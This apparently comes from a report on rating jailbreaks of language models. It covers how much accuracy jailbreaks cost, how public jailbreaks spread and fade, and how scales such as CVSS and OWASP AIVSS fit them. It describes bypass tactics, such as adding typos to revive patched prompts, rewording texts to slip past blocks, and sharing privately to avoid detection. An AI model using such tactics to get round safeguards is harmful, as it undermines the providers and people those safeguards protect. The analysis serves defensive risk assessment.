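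(accuracy without safeguards − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without safeguards

where the jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions that the model answered. A fall from 90% to 45% is a tax of 50%. Jailbreaks with similar success rates had very different taxes. Filling the prompt with examples of compliance cost little accuracy. The 92% loss on maths that Gleave cited came from an attack in which another model rewrites the request. The same method could give user studies a harmless task that the model really does refuse.

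The jailbreak tax has fallen as models have improved. When Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, ran their 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks, the small model Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, using its maximum reasoning, lost 7.7%, and only 2% under Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 as an agent, some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%.

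A novice would probably lose more than these averages suggest. For each jailbreak and benchmark, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score. No single way was best for more than 20% of the jailbreaks, and someone without an answer key couldn't tell which to use.

Novices are also worse at noticing errors. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, 83% of the novices with models tried to verify what the models told them. Yet when they reported being 100% confident in an answer, their average score was about 45%. If a model gets each step of a ten-step procedure right 95% of the time, all ten will be right 60% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers the accuracy of each step to 90%, the chance of getting all ten right falls to 35%. An expert who catches and corrects four out of five of the model's errors would still end up with a correct procedure 82% of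 the time.

The effect depends on the field. A novice who asks for code can run it and paste any error message back into the chat, so the computer does some of the checking. A mistake in a laboratory procedure may not show up for days, and the novice may not know which step caused it.

### X and Y in the hands of novices

The tester now runs a small study of the two invented findings on M1. The task is a harmless stand-in for one in D1, which the vendor has set the model to refuse. The novices have neither skill with language models nor expertise in the field, while the specialists have only the expertise. Each group has 20 people, two hours and no web access.

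| Group | Got a real answer | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with no jailbreak | 0 | 0 |
| Novices with X's text | 18 | 7 |
| Novices with Y's text | 16 | 6 |
| Specialists with X's text | 18 | 15 |

Novices can use X about as easily as Y once they have the text. A rater who recorded only the 40 hours it took to find X would wrongly conclude that novices can't use it. Most novices still fail to complete the task with either jailbreak. The specialists do much better with the same text, so the main obstacle is probably a lack of knowledge of the field.

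X should therefore get separate ratings as very hard to find and easy to reuse. Y is equally easy to reuse, but its text is already on a forum, so the effort of finding it no longer protects anyone. The same will be true of X if its text leaks.

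## Tracking how far a jailbreak has spread online

Anyone who finds the forum thread can use Finding Y. Nobody knows how many people have done so. The tester can count the traces that a public jailbreak leaves, but each kind of trace can be misleading.

| What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Date of the first post | The text may have circulated privately for months |
| Sites and accounts that share it | One person may run several accounts |
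| Copies and edited versions | Some come from people who never tried the jailbreak |
| Time between first and last post | People may keep sharing a text that has stopped working |
| Offers on criminal markets | Sellers exaggerate, and buyers may never see the text |
| Attempts in a provider's logs | The provider counts only the attempts it recognises |

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how far jailbreaks had spread online. They collected posts, separated jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, grouped near-copies, dated them and retested them on newer versions of a model. Later researchers have reused their method and data.

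### Collecting and sorting the posts

The study covers the period from December 2022, just after ChatGPT's launch, to December 2023. Shen and colleagues extracted 15,140 prompts from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three websites for sharing prompts and two existing datasets. Of these prompts, 1,405 were jailbreaks.

The original study relied mainly on users' labels for their own posts to tell jailbreaks from other prompts. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly. But people who post "jailbreaks" use the word loosely. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) relabelled prompts from the same collection for *JailbreaksOverTime* because they needed templates that work with any harmful request. They started with 3,219 prompts, more than the 1,405 in the original study, and had 2,674 after removing duplicates. Only about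 a third of these were reusable templates. Another 1,036 were single-purpose role-play scenarios, often long stories meant to draw out explicit content. A raw count of jailbreak posts can therefore be about three times the number of reusable jailbreaks.

Shen and colleagues grouped near-copies by measuring how many characters would have to change to turn one prompt into another. They linked the pairs that were similar enough and used an algorithm to find clusters among the links. This gave 131 clusters, which they call "communities", although they are groups of prompts, not people. A complete rewrite of the same idea would fall in a different cluster, so a tester who counts all the prompts that one fix would stop as a single finding might end up with fewer than 131 findings.

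Near-copies can also end up back in the data after the sorting. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 312 usable prompts from Discord, Reddit, the code-sharing site GitHub and security forums between January and May 2025, and had 198 left after removing near-copies. They applied 71 transformations to the prompts, such as translation or added emotional pressure, and tested the results on nine commercial models. For 198 prompts, that takes about 126,500 tests, but they report 199,368 and attribute the difference to retries. Since 312 × 71 × 9 is exactly 199,368, they probably tested the near-copies too, which would count the most-copied jailbreaks several times in the results.

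### Who shares jailbreaks, and where

Most accounts that share a jailbreak share only one. In the study by Shen and colleagues, this was true of 632 out of 803 accounts. But 28 accounts kept posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly moved on from GPT-3.5 to newer models. If an account like that posted a jailbreak, the vendor should expect a new version soon after the first fix.

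Jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. The cluster that gave the study its name appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. Reddit and Discord supplied 62% to 100% of each month's jailbreaks until August 2023, but from September the websites supplied more than 75%. Some users had begun to package a jailbreak with a model so that visitors could use it without copying anything.

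In the 2025 collection by Gasmi and colleagues, 43% of the prompts came from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from GitHub and 8% from security forums. The researchers didn't monitor the prompt-sharing websites, so these figures don't show that people had moved back to Discord. Any fixed list of sources has this problem. If a platform removes a jailbreak group and its members move to a server that nobody is monitoring, spread will appear to fall.

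Closing a site doesn't erase its jailbreaks either. JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks, is no longer maintained, but Piet and colleagues recovered 76 templates and their vote counts from 188 archived copies of it. They used the votes to estimate which jailbreaks people were using. They assumed that novices pick a jailbreak in proportion to its net votes, v, while experienced users pick in proportion to how fast its votes are rising, v′. If half the users belong to each group, the expected share of use for jailbreak i is

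½ × vᵢ / Σvⱼ + ½ × v′ᵢ / Σv′ⱼ

where the sums leave out negative values. Suppose one jailbreak has 900 votes and gains 10 a day, while a newer one has 100 votes and gains 30 a day. The newer one has a tenth of the votes but an estimated 42.5% of the use. Nobody observed what the users actually chose, so the formula is only a plausible guess. Still, it's a good reason to record how fast a jailbreak is spreading as well as its total.

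Private groups are the largest gap in tracking. One cluster in the study by Shen and colleagues took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. The comments suggest the delay was deliberate, since users asked each other not to post the jailbreak publicly in case someone detected it. A tester who watched only Reddit would have dated it almost five months late. Those Discord servers were still listed in a public directory, which a careful criminal group would avoid.

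### How long a public jailbreak lasts

About 91% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones appeared on seven sources, came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. The longest-running of the larger clusters lasted 280 days.

Shen and colleagues suggest that effective jailbreaks are shared more, which keeps them in circulation. That's plausible, but a cluster with more posts is also likely to have a longer gap between its first and last, which would explain part of the difference in lifetime. The study also ended before some clusters stopped spreading. People were still posting one large cluster in mid-December 2023, four months after it first appeared in mid-August, so its recorded lifetime of 123 days is a minimum.

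These figures measure only how long people shared a jailbreak. To test how long jailbreaks worked, the researchers took five prompts from each of the 11 largest clusters and 129 from the rest. They combined these prompts with 390 forbidden questions and ran them on three versions of GPT-3.5. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Version | No jailbreak | Large clusters, average | Other clusters, average | Best prompt, large clusters | Best prompt, other clusters |
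|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0 | 68.5 | 64.4 | 99.8 | 100 |
| June 2023 | 41.3 | 67.1 | 61.4 | 99.7 | 100 |
| November 2023 | 41.6 | 10.3 | 16.2 | 47.7 | 86.7 |

The rate without a jailbreak is high because many of the questions were mild, such as requests for legal or financial advice. On questions about illegal activity, the March version answered 5% without a jailbreak and 52% with one.

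The public jailbreaks worked almost as well in June as in March, but most of them failed on the November version. That version even refused to add 1 and 1 when the sum came inside one of the old jailbreaks, so OpenAI had probably added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreak text itself. Questions asked without a jailbreak now succeeded four times as often as those asked with one. Yet five of the 11 largest clusters of jailbreaks had new posts after the November version came out. Some posters may have been using other models, but a tester who judged by recent posts alone would have rated these jailbreaks as active threats.

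The less popular jailbreaks held up slightly better, and three of the 129 still worked more than 80% of the time. This fits the idea that providers concentrate on texts that circulate widely, and it means a jailbreak with few copies may outlast a popular one.

### Whether the idea outlives the text

Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks because they expected providers to have patched the exact texts. They also expected the underlying mechanism to carry over to a new text, but they didn't test either expectation.

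The GPT-3.5 results partly support them. Adding typos to 5% of the words raised the average success rate on the November version from 10% to 39%, and the best prompt's rate from 48% to 78%. With typos in 10% of the words, the best prompt reached 86%. Light editing made the strongest jailbreaks work again, but the average one still did no better than asking the question without a jailbreak.

Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of their collection and then left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. It would probably have missed far more if users had kept inventing entirely new methods. The slow change also helps defenders, because a detector that has learned the general pattern can recognise many of the reworked versions. However, the researchers drew most of their jailbreaks from the JailbreakChat votes.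 Votes accumulate, so old jailbreaks stayed common in the sample, which may have made the change look slower than it was.

The exact text of a jailbreak becomes less effective only if the provider patches it, and the public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked on the next model without changes.

### Sales to criminals

A sale is stronger evidence of harmful intent than a forum post, since fewer people will pay for a jailbreak out of curiosity. In July 2026, *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) described a Russian-speaking hacker who had built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. Three days later, *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* (Antipov, 2026) reported that other cybercriminals had begun to test the bypass and pass it on.

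A jailbreak sold as a service may leave no copies to count. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a chatbot that its owners marketed to cybercriminals by subscription in August 2026. It appeared in Google's search results and had a public price page. Researchers at the security company ThreatDown found that it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. Customers of such a service can use a jailbreak without seeing its text. A count of posts would therefore put the jailbreak's spread close to zero, even though it could have hundreds of users with no skill. The number of subscribers would be a better measure, if researchers could get it.

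Not every service on these markets depends on a jailbreak. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found a subscription service that can write malware, which the seller offered as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. An advertisement for "uncensored AI" is therefore not evidence that a particular jailbreak has spread, unless someone can link the service to the model behind it.

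### What a provider can see in its own logs

A provider can search its logs for a jailbreak's text and count how many accounts tried it and how many attempts worked. This comes closer to measuring use than any method available to outsiders. Reworked versions are harder to find. Piet and colleagues propose starting with conversations in which the model gave a harmful answer. Another model separates the request from the wrapper, the jailbreak text around it, and the system then tries the wrapper with ten harmful requests of different kinds. If the answers show at least five kinds of harm, the system flags the wrapper as a reusable jailbreak.

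In their tests, this method missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. If 100 conversations in a million contained a working jailbreak, it would find about 96 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Somebody has to check the flagged conversations before anyone uses them to measure spread.

The count also depends on how a study defines a successful jailbreak. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* finds 36,288 in 2.2 million logged conversations, or 1.6%. It counts any conversation in which an automated scorer rated both the user's and the model's messages as toxic. This definition could include a crude joke and miss a polite request for help with a weapon.

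Published threat reports from providers mostly count accounts or describe cases. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse that its automated safeguards or investigators had identified. That total excludes any accounts it didn't detect, and the banned accounts may have used many different methods or no jailbreak at all. An account can also belong to a victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's AI access key and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks.

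The same report gives an example of how an idea can spread without copied text. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group using AI to carry out largely autonomous attacks. By September 2026, it had seen the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of it. Counting identical prompts would have missed this spread. However, the example concerns an attack method rather than a jailbreak, and Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable.

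### From posts to harm

A posted jailbreak leads to harm only if someone reads it, tries it for a harmful purpose, gets a useful answer and acts on it. Most probably fail at one of these steps. In the tests by Gasmi and colleagues, only 2.0% of attempts with public jailbreaks produced harmful content. The paper also gives rates of 11% and 17% for its two risk categories, but these seem to count a prompt as successful if it worked on any of the nine models.

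Research on prompt injection has also found that hostile instructions can be online without having much effect. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) uses archived copies of web pages to check how long such instructions had been online. In the researchers' tests on closed models, such instructions had any effect in only 5 of 800 trials.

A jailbreak's popularity is also a poor guide to how well it works. On the March version of GPT-3.5, prompts from the large clusters succeeded only four percentage points more often than the others. The many role-play scenarios suggest that people often share jailbreaks for entertainment.

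A widely shared jailbreak can still be dangerous, because a few serious users are enough to cause harm. Suppose that 10,000 people see Y, 1,000 try it, and ten of those want to cause serious harm. If 30% of the ten complete the task, as the novices did in the invented user study, three succeed. Now suppose that X leaks to a private group of 20 specialists who all want to cause harm. The specialists in that study completed the task 75% of the time, so 15 would succeed. That is five times as many as for Y, yet a search of public forums would find only Y's readers.

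### Whether a secret finding should score lower

A jailbreak's present spread is the number of people who have it now, and its potential spread is the number who would have it if it became public. Jailbreak X has almost no present spread, but its potential spread is large because novices can easily use its text.

The main reason to score a secret finding lower is that engineers have limited time, and a jailbreak that thousands of people are using needs attention before one that only its finder knows. Many jailbreaks also disappear without spreading widely. Scoring every secret finding as though it were already public can't help engineers decide what to fix first.

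The best time to fix a jailbreak is before it spreads, but scoring it low because it hasn't spread yet could delay the fix until it's too late. It would also give a finder who reports privately a lower score than one who posts the text first. And secrecy is hard to confirm, because a search may find no posts even if a criminal group has been using the jailbreak for months.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* adds a reason to take sophisticated secret findings especially seriously. If ordinary users rarely write jailbreaks more complex than normal chat, a researcher who publishes a more complicated one could give them a method they wouldn't have found themselves, before providers have time to adapt. The data can't show that this has happened, but the possibility is consistent with X, which took an expert 40 hours to find.

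The longer a fix will take, the less secrecy should lower the score. The formula for repeated tries also works for repeated months. Suppose X has a 5% chance of becoming public each month, and 1,000 people would pick it up. If the vendor needs three months for a fix, the chance of a leak is 14%, so on average about 140 people would get the text before the fix. If the vendor needs a year, the chance is 46% and the average is about 460. Forecasters can use records of past exploitation for software flaws, but for a jailbreak the monthly chance is mostly a guess. The tester should therefore report present and potential spread separately. Vendors can use present spread to decide what to fix first, but a lack of posts shouldn't lower the estimate of how bad a leak would be.

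### Rating Y after posting, patching and reworking

The table tracks Y on M1 in domain D1, using invented numbers. The ratings are for M1's vendor, and present spread counts only versions that still work on M1.

| Day | Event | Copies online | Posted text works | Reworked text works | Present spread | Potential spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The finder keeps Y private | 0 | 80% | Not yet written | Low | High |
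| 20 | The forum thread has grown | 30 | 80% | Not yet written | High | High |
| 30 | The vendor blocks the posted text | 45 | 4% | Not yet written | Low | High |
| 37 | A reader posts a reworked version | 70 | 4% | 76% | High | High |
| 90 | The vendor fixes the underlying weakness | 160 | 3% | 8% | Low | Low |

The number of copies only goes up and is highest on day 90, when Y is least useful on M1. On day 30, the tester should lower the rating for present spread but not the rating for potential spread, because the tester already knows that Y survives rewording and can expect someone to get around the block.

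Gasmi and colleagues propose a score out of 100 with similar adjustments, falling by 5 to 20 points when a vendor responds effectively and rising by 5 to 15 when new variants appear. If Y starts at 60, the weak fix on day 30 might lower it to 55, and the reworked version might then raise it to 70, higher than before the fix. The increase makes some sense because the reworking shows that people are still improving Y. But the full score already includes how widely and how fast a jailbreak is spreading, so the increase may count the same activity twice. Gasmi and colleagues also collected only one snapshot and never tested whether these adjustments predict anything.

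The plan to retest after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days is more immediately useful. If M1's vendor restarts that schedule after each fix, the 7-day check on day 37 will catch the reworked version on the day it appears. The vendors of M3, M4 and M5 have fixed nothing, so the original text still works on their models 80% of the time. On day 90, they should still rate Y's spread as high.

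## How software security scores the reach of a flaw

The vendor of M1 has several measurements of Finding Y but no single rating to act on. Software companies have dealt with a similar problem for about twenty years, because they receive more reports of flaws than they can fix at once. Most use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. The score depends partly on who could attack and from where, but not on how many people run the software.

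### What goes into a CVSS score

FIRST, a nonprofit that supports security response teams, maintains the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023). The system sorts the metrics that affect the score into three groups. Base metrics describe the flaw itself and should be the same for everyone. The threat metric records whether anyone is exploiting the flaw yet. Environmental metrics let an organisation adjust the score for its own computers, for instance if a firewall blocks the attack.

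The vendor usually fills in the base metrics and leaves the rest to its customers. Six parts of the base score concern reach.

| Metric | What gives the highest score |
|---|---|
| Attack vector | The attacker can strike over the internet, without being nearby or touching the machine |
| Attack complexity | The attacker has no built-in protections to get around |
| Attack requirements | The attack works under nearly all conditions, without lucky timing |
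| Privileges required | The attacker needs no account |
| User interaction | No victim has to click or open anything |
| Effects on subsequent systems | The damage passes to other systems |

FIRST says it rates internet attacks highest because of the number of possible attackers. These metrics therefore measure something close to a jailbreak's accessibility. An account that anyone can create for free generally doesn't count as a privilege. Scorers also assume that the attacker already knows everything about the flaw, so a flaw that took a year to find can score the same as one that took an hour.

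### From a vector to a number

The scorer writes the chosen values as a string called a vector. One example in the specification begins with AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:H/UI:N. This attack works over a network (AV:N), has low complexity (AC:L), needs no special conditions (AT:N), requires administrator privileges (PR:H) and needs no help from a victim (UI:N). The next three entries cover damage to the flawed system. In this example, the attacker can read some restricted data and alter some of it, but can't interrupt the service. The last three cover damage to other systems, and here there is none.

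With the threat and environmental metrics included, about 15 million vectors are possible. FIRST grouped them into 270 classes of roughly equal severity and asked experts to compare examples from different classes. It used the resulting ranking to build a table that gives each class a top score. A vector less severe than the worst in its class scores slightly below that.

The example belongs to a class with a top score of 5.3, in which the worst flaws require only an ordinary user's privileges. This one requires an administrator's, which is one step milder. FIRST's calculator treats that step as a quarter of the way to the next class down, whose top score is 2.4. It then averages the reduction over the three groups of metrics that have a lower class to fall to. The other two of those groups are already at the top of their range and contribute zero:

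5.3 − (¼ × (5.3 − 2.4) + 0 + 0) / 3 = 5.06

This rounds to 5.1. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are "medium", those from 7.0 to 8.9 "high", and anything above that "critical".

If nobody fills in the threat metric, the calculator uses the value for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. A base score is therefore a worst case, and many organisations use only that score. The US government's main vulnerability database, NVD, supplies only base metrics. README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here's what's changed* quotes Christopher Turner, who advises the database, as saying that relying on base metrics alone is "simply incorrect".

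### Why installations don't count

The flaw in the example scores 5.1 whether the program has ten users or ten million. FIRST lists the number of customers affected among the factors outside the scope of CVSS and suggests that organisations consider it separately.

Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in logging software that a huge number of other programs used, scores 10.0 in *v3.1 vs v4.0*, an online guide to the two versions. It scores this high because an attacker could attack over the internet without an account or a victim's help, take complete control and then damage other systems. The same flaw in a hobbyist's program with five users would also score 10.0.

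An earlier version of CVSS, version 2 from 2007, did account for the share of machines affected, through an optional environmental metric called target distribution. According to CERT/CC's *Target Distribution*, the metric approximates the percentage of systems in an environment that a flaw could affect. The formula multiplied the whole score by 0.25 if that share was small, 0.75 if it was medium and 1 if it was large. An 8.0 flaw on a small share of a company's machines could therefore fall to 2.0.

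Target distribution covered only one organisation's computers, so it did not measure how widespread a flaw was worldwide. CVSS version 3 dropped it in 2015. Safe Security's *CVSS v2 vs CVSS v3* explains that the new environmental metrics instead let an organisation change the base values to suit its own systems. For example, a company can now record that its firewall makes an attack harder, but not that only three of its machines are vulnerable.

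This division of labour makes sense for software that customers run themselves, because the vendor knows how the flaw works and each customer knows where the program is installed. The division suits a hosted AI model less well, because the vendor runs the model for everyone and a customer can't see how other people use it.

### DREAD and the trouble with averages

Microsoft's older DREAD scheme gave points for the number of users affected. The name stands for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. In the common version, the scorer rates each factor from 0 to 10 and averages the five ratings.

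Averaging lets wide reach make up for low damage. A flaw that affects everyone and is trivial to find, repeat and exploit, but rates only 2 for damage, scores (2 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 5 = 8.4. It ranks above a flaw that rates 10 for damage and 5 on everything else, which scores 6.

Discoverability caused a separate argument. If a flaw scores lower because it is hard to find, the vendor may delay the repair and rely on nobody finding it. Some teams responded by always giving discoverability the maximum score, and others left it out. CVSS avoids the problem by assuming the attacker knows about the flaw.

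Microsoft had stopped using DREAD by 2008, largely because people rated the same threat differently and then argued about the ratings. Some courses still teach it, and some companies still use it in their own procedures.

### Separate tools for separate questions

Attackers may ignore a severe flaw and widely exploit a moderate one, so security teams combine CVSS severity scores with other tools.

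The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It is a statistical model trained on records of past attacks, and it updates its estimates daily. It doesn't estimate how much damage an attack would do. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 and an EPSS probability of 0.1% would be severe if exploited, but probably nobody will try to exploit it in the next 30 days.

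Since 2021, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has kept a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It adds a flaw only if there is reliable evidence of real attacks, a clear way to fix or contain the problem, and a CVE number, the public identifier for a software flaw. US civilian agencies have had to repair the listed flaws by set dates. A flaw is either listed or not, and one that attackers are using in secret won't be listed.

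Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. For a vendor, the questions include whether attackers are using the flaw, how much control it gives them, how useful it is to them and whether the public could get hurt. The answers lead to one of four actions, from deferring the repair to starting it immediately. Reach is part of usefulness, which depends on whether attackers can automate the attack across many targets and how much they gain from each success. An attack on a central mail server, for example, yields more than an attack on one person's mail program.

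CVSS 4.0 includes the same two questions as optional information, but the answers never change the score. *CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC*, from the CERT Coordination Center, which helped to develop SSVC, describes SSVC as a complement to CVSS, not a replacement. Analysts could apply an SSVC tree to a jailbreak fairly easily. But most jailbreaks have no CVE number, so they would usually have no EPSS estimate or entry in CISA's catalogue.

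### Whether people give the same flaw the same score

A standard scale is of little use if the score depends on who assigns it. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to score descriptions of common software flaws with version 3.1. They disagreed about particular metrics even for some of the most widespread types of flaw. When 59 of the users later scored the same flaws again, 68% changed at least some of their severity ratings. Part of the disagreement therefore came from individuals scoring inconsistently, not from differences in training or employer.

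Most participants knew about such problems and still found CVSS useful. That's reasonable if they use it to sort thousands of flaws roughly, since misplacing a few does limited harm. Their view is less reassuring when a company relies on a single score to decide how to handle an individual report.

The formula in versions 3 and 3.1 attracted a different criticism. As Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* describes, it assigned a number to each value and calculated exploitability and impact separately. An attack over the internet got 0.85, for example, and one from a neighbouring network got 0.62. The scorer has established only that the first is worse than the second, but the numbers imply that it is 1.37 times as bad. The formula then added exploitability to impact, which a critique on dotat.at compares to "adding miles to minutes".

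The maintainers replied that the numbers came from expert judgement. They had scored real flaws, agreed on how severe each should be and adjusted the formula to match. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), several of whom were maintainers, tested how well this had worked by comparing the version 3 formula with scores built from the maintainers' rankings. The two differed by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most, less than the 0.5 the specification allowed.

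This addresses the criticism that the constants were arbitrary, but it shows only that the formula reproduces what a particular group of experts believes, not that flaws with higher scores do more harm. Version 4.0 went further by dropping the formula and ranking whole classes of flaws directly. The small adjustments within each class still use arithmetic, but FIRST intended them to be no larger than the experts' uncertainty about the ranking.

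### Trying the old scales on attacks against language models

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, December 2024) is the most direct test of whether these scales suit AI. It covers 56 published attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types. The types include jailbreaks that need access to a model's internals, jailbreaks that don't, prompt injection, and planting harmful material in training data.

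The researchers scored every attack with DREAD, CVSS, SSVC and the OWASP Risk Rating, a scale designed for web applications. Three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity) proposed the scores. The researchers questioned any reasoning that looked mistaken and then averaged the results. For the numerical scales, they used the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) to measure how much the scores differed.

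Many of the metrics hardly varied. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks, since people mostly reach language models over the internet. A working demonstration existed for 53, as expected in a sample drawn largely from research papers. Among the eight jailbreaks that needed no access to the model's internals, "affected users" was always 7 or 8 out of 10, and discoverability was always 5 or 6. Their total DREAD scores ranged from 6.6 to 7.8, with a coefficient of variation of about 6%.

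One of those eight was "Do Anything Now", the jailbreak that gave the study by Shen and colleagues its name. It got the same CVSS vector and score, 6.5, as an attack designed to extract private information from a model. Their DREAD scores differed by only 0.2 points.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that existing scales are inadequate for these attacks. Their results support a narrower conclusion, that several of the metrics carry almost no information when every target is an online language model. Low variation is a fault only if the attacks differ in severity, and the study had no separate measure of harm to check this. Averaging three sets of scores also pulls them towards the middle. The scales did separate some attacks. For example, SSVC recommended immediate action on six of the eight jailbreaks that used a model's internals and a scheduled repair for the other two.

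The scores also contain mistakes. Four of the jailbreaks that used a model's internals have identical CVSS vectors, for which the formula gives 7.5, but the study scores one of them 7.1. The study also used the older CVSS metrics, although version 4.0 had been out for a year.

To check their method, the researchers had the AI systems score nine ordinary software flaws that already had published ratings. Seven of the nine CVSS vectors matched the published ones exactly, but only one of the nine sets of SSVC answers did. The flaws dated from 2014 to 2019, and the published CVSS vectors could have been in the systems' training data, so their scores for new attacks on language models may be less reliable than the seven matches suggest.

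### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of web security risks, is adapting CVSS for AI. The text in the project's code repository, *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, concentrates on language models and cloud services. Version 0.8 is about agents instead. Huang (2026) announced it in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

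The scorer starts with the CVSS 4.0 base score, B, then rates the agent on ten characteristics that could make a flaw worse. These include acting without human approval, having powerful tools, remembering past sessions and working with other agents. Each gets 0, 0.5 or 1, and their sum is F. The score is

(B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

where T reflects whether attackers are using the flaw and M reflects how well existing protections work. T is 1 for active attacks, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if neither is known. M runs from 1 for weak protections down to 0.67 for strong ones.

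In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant over a long conversation until it gives inaccurate answers. CVSS rates this 2.1, or low. The assistant's characteristics add up to 6.5, T is 0.97 and M is 1, so the score is

2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 7.08

or 7.1, which is high. OWASP's advice for such cases is to restrict the agent, for example by giving it less memory or more supervision, because repairing the original flaw would barely lower the score.

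The formula pushes nearly everything towards the top of the scale, though the idea that the same flaw is more dangerous in a more powerful agent is sound. OWASP scores ten examples with CVSS ratings from 2.1 to 9.4. CVSS rates three as critical, three as high, three as medium and one as low. After the adjustment, seven are critical and three are high. With the same assistant and the same T and M, any flaw that CVSS rates at 1.8 or more would be rated high or critical.

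The adjustment mostly preserves the order of the flaws in OWASP's own examples, although OWASP warns that it can change the order considerably. Apart from two flaws that were tied, only one pair changes places. The ten sums of agent characteristics all lie between 6.5 and 9.5, so the adjustment changes every flaw's score by a similar amount.

OWASP also tells users not to average its scores, because they are ranks, so the gap between 5 and 6 may not equal the gap between 9 and 10. It recommends treating all scores within a band as equal. That is good advice, but the formula itself subtracts, multiplies and adds a CVSS score that is also based on ranks. OWASP calls the lower limit of 0.67 for M provisional and plans to adjust it when organisations report their experience. It is also drafting an SSVC decision tree for agents, which would avoid most of the arithmetic.

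For rating breadth, the formula's larger gap is that it leaves out measured success rates, the number of harmful requests a jailbreak unlocks and the number of models it works on. The agent's unpredictability raises the score, but an attack that works 15% of the time can still score the same as one that works 80% of the time.

### What is different about a jailbreak

Many software flaws give the same result every time. CVSS partly accounts for those that don't. An attack that may need several tries, such as one that depends on timing, gets the less severe of the two values for attack requirements. But a jailbreak that works on one try in two and one that works on one try in a thousand could both get that value. The metric also wouldn't distinguish a jailbreak that works some of the time on any request from one that works every time but only on a few requests.

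Repairs to AI models are also less definite. The maker of an ordinary program can usually release a corrected version and say which older versions are affected. A model's vendor may block a text, add a filter or retrain the model, but each of these may stop only some versions of a jailbreak. The maintainers of a list like CISA's, which requires a clear remedy, would have trouble deciding whether M1's vendor fixed Finding Y by blocking the posted text, because a reworded version worked a week later.

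The biggest mismatch is in who gets hurt. The base score measures damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems, but a successful jailbreak can give an attacker instructions for a weapon without leaking any data or disrupting the model for other users. The weapon's victims may have no connection to any computer the scorer is considering.

CVSS 4.0 has a safety value for predictable injuries to people, which can raise the score considerably. But only an organisation using the software can apply it, as an environmental adjustment for how it has deployed the system. The value is the same for one serious injury and for many deaths, so CVSS doesn't count victims, just as it doesn't count installations. Gaps like these are one reason several groups have built separate scales for jailbreaks.

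### Findings X and Y under CVSS

Suppose a tester scores both invented findings on M1 with CVSS 4.0. An attacker can use either over the internet, with a free account and no help from a victim. The 40 hours the expert spent finding X don't affect the score, because the tester assumes the attacker already has the text.

The tester then has to choose an impact. M1 did something its vendor had forbidden, so the tester records a low loss of integrity and no other damage. This gives both findings the same base score.

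| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Base score | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Threat metric | Unreported | Attacked |
| Score with the threat metric | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| Base score if the loss of integrity is high | 8.7 | 8.7 |

A colleague who rated the loss of integrity high would move both base scores from medium to high, and the definitions don't clearly rule out either rating. The threat metric separates the findings because people are already using Y, while nobody but the reporter is known to have X. If X's text leaked and people began using it, its score would rise from 2.7 to 6.9. Neither finding's score on M1 would change if X worked in one domain instead of five, or if Y worked on one model instead of five.

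## Combining the measurements into one score

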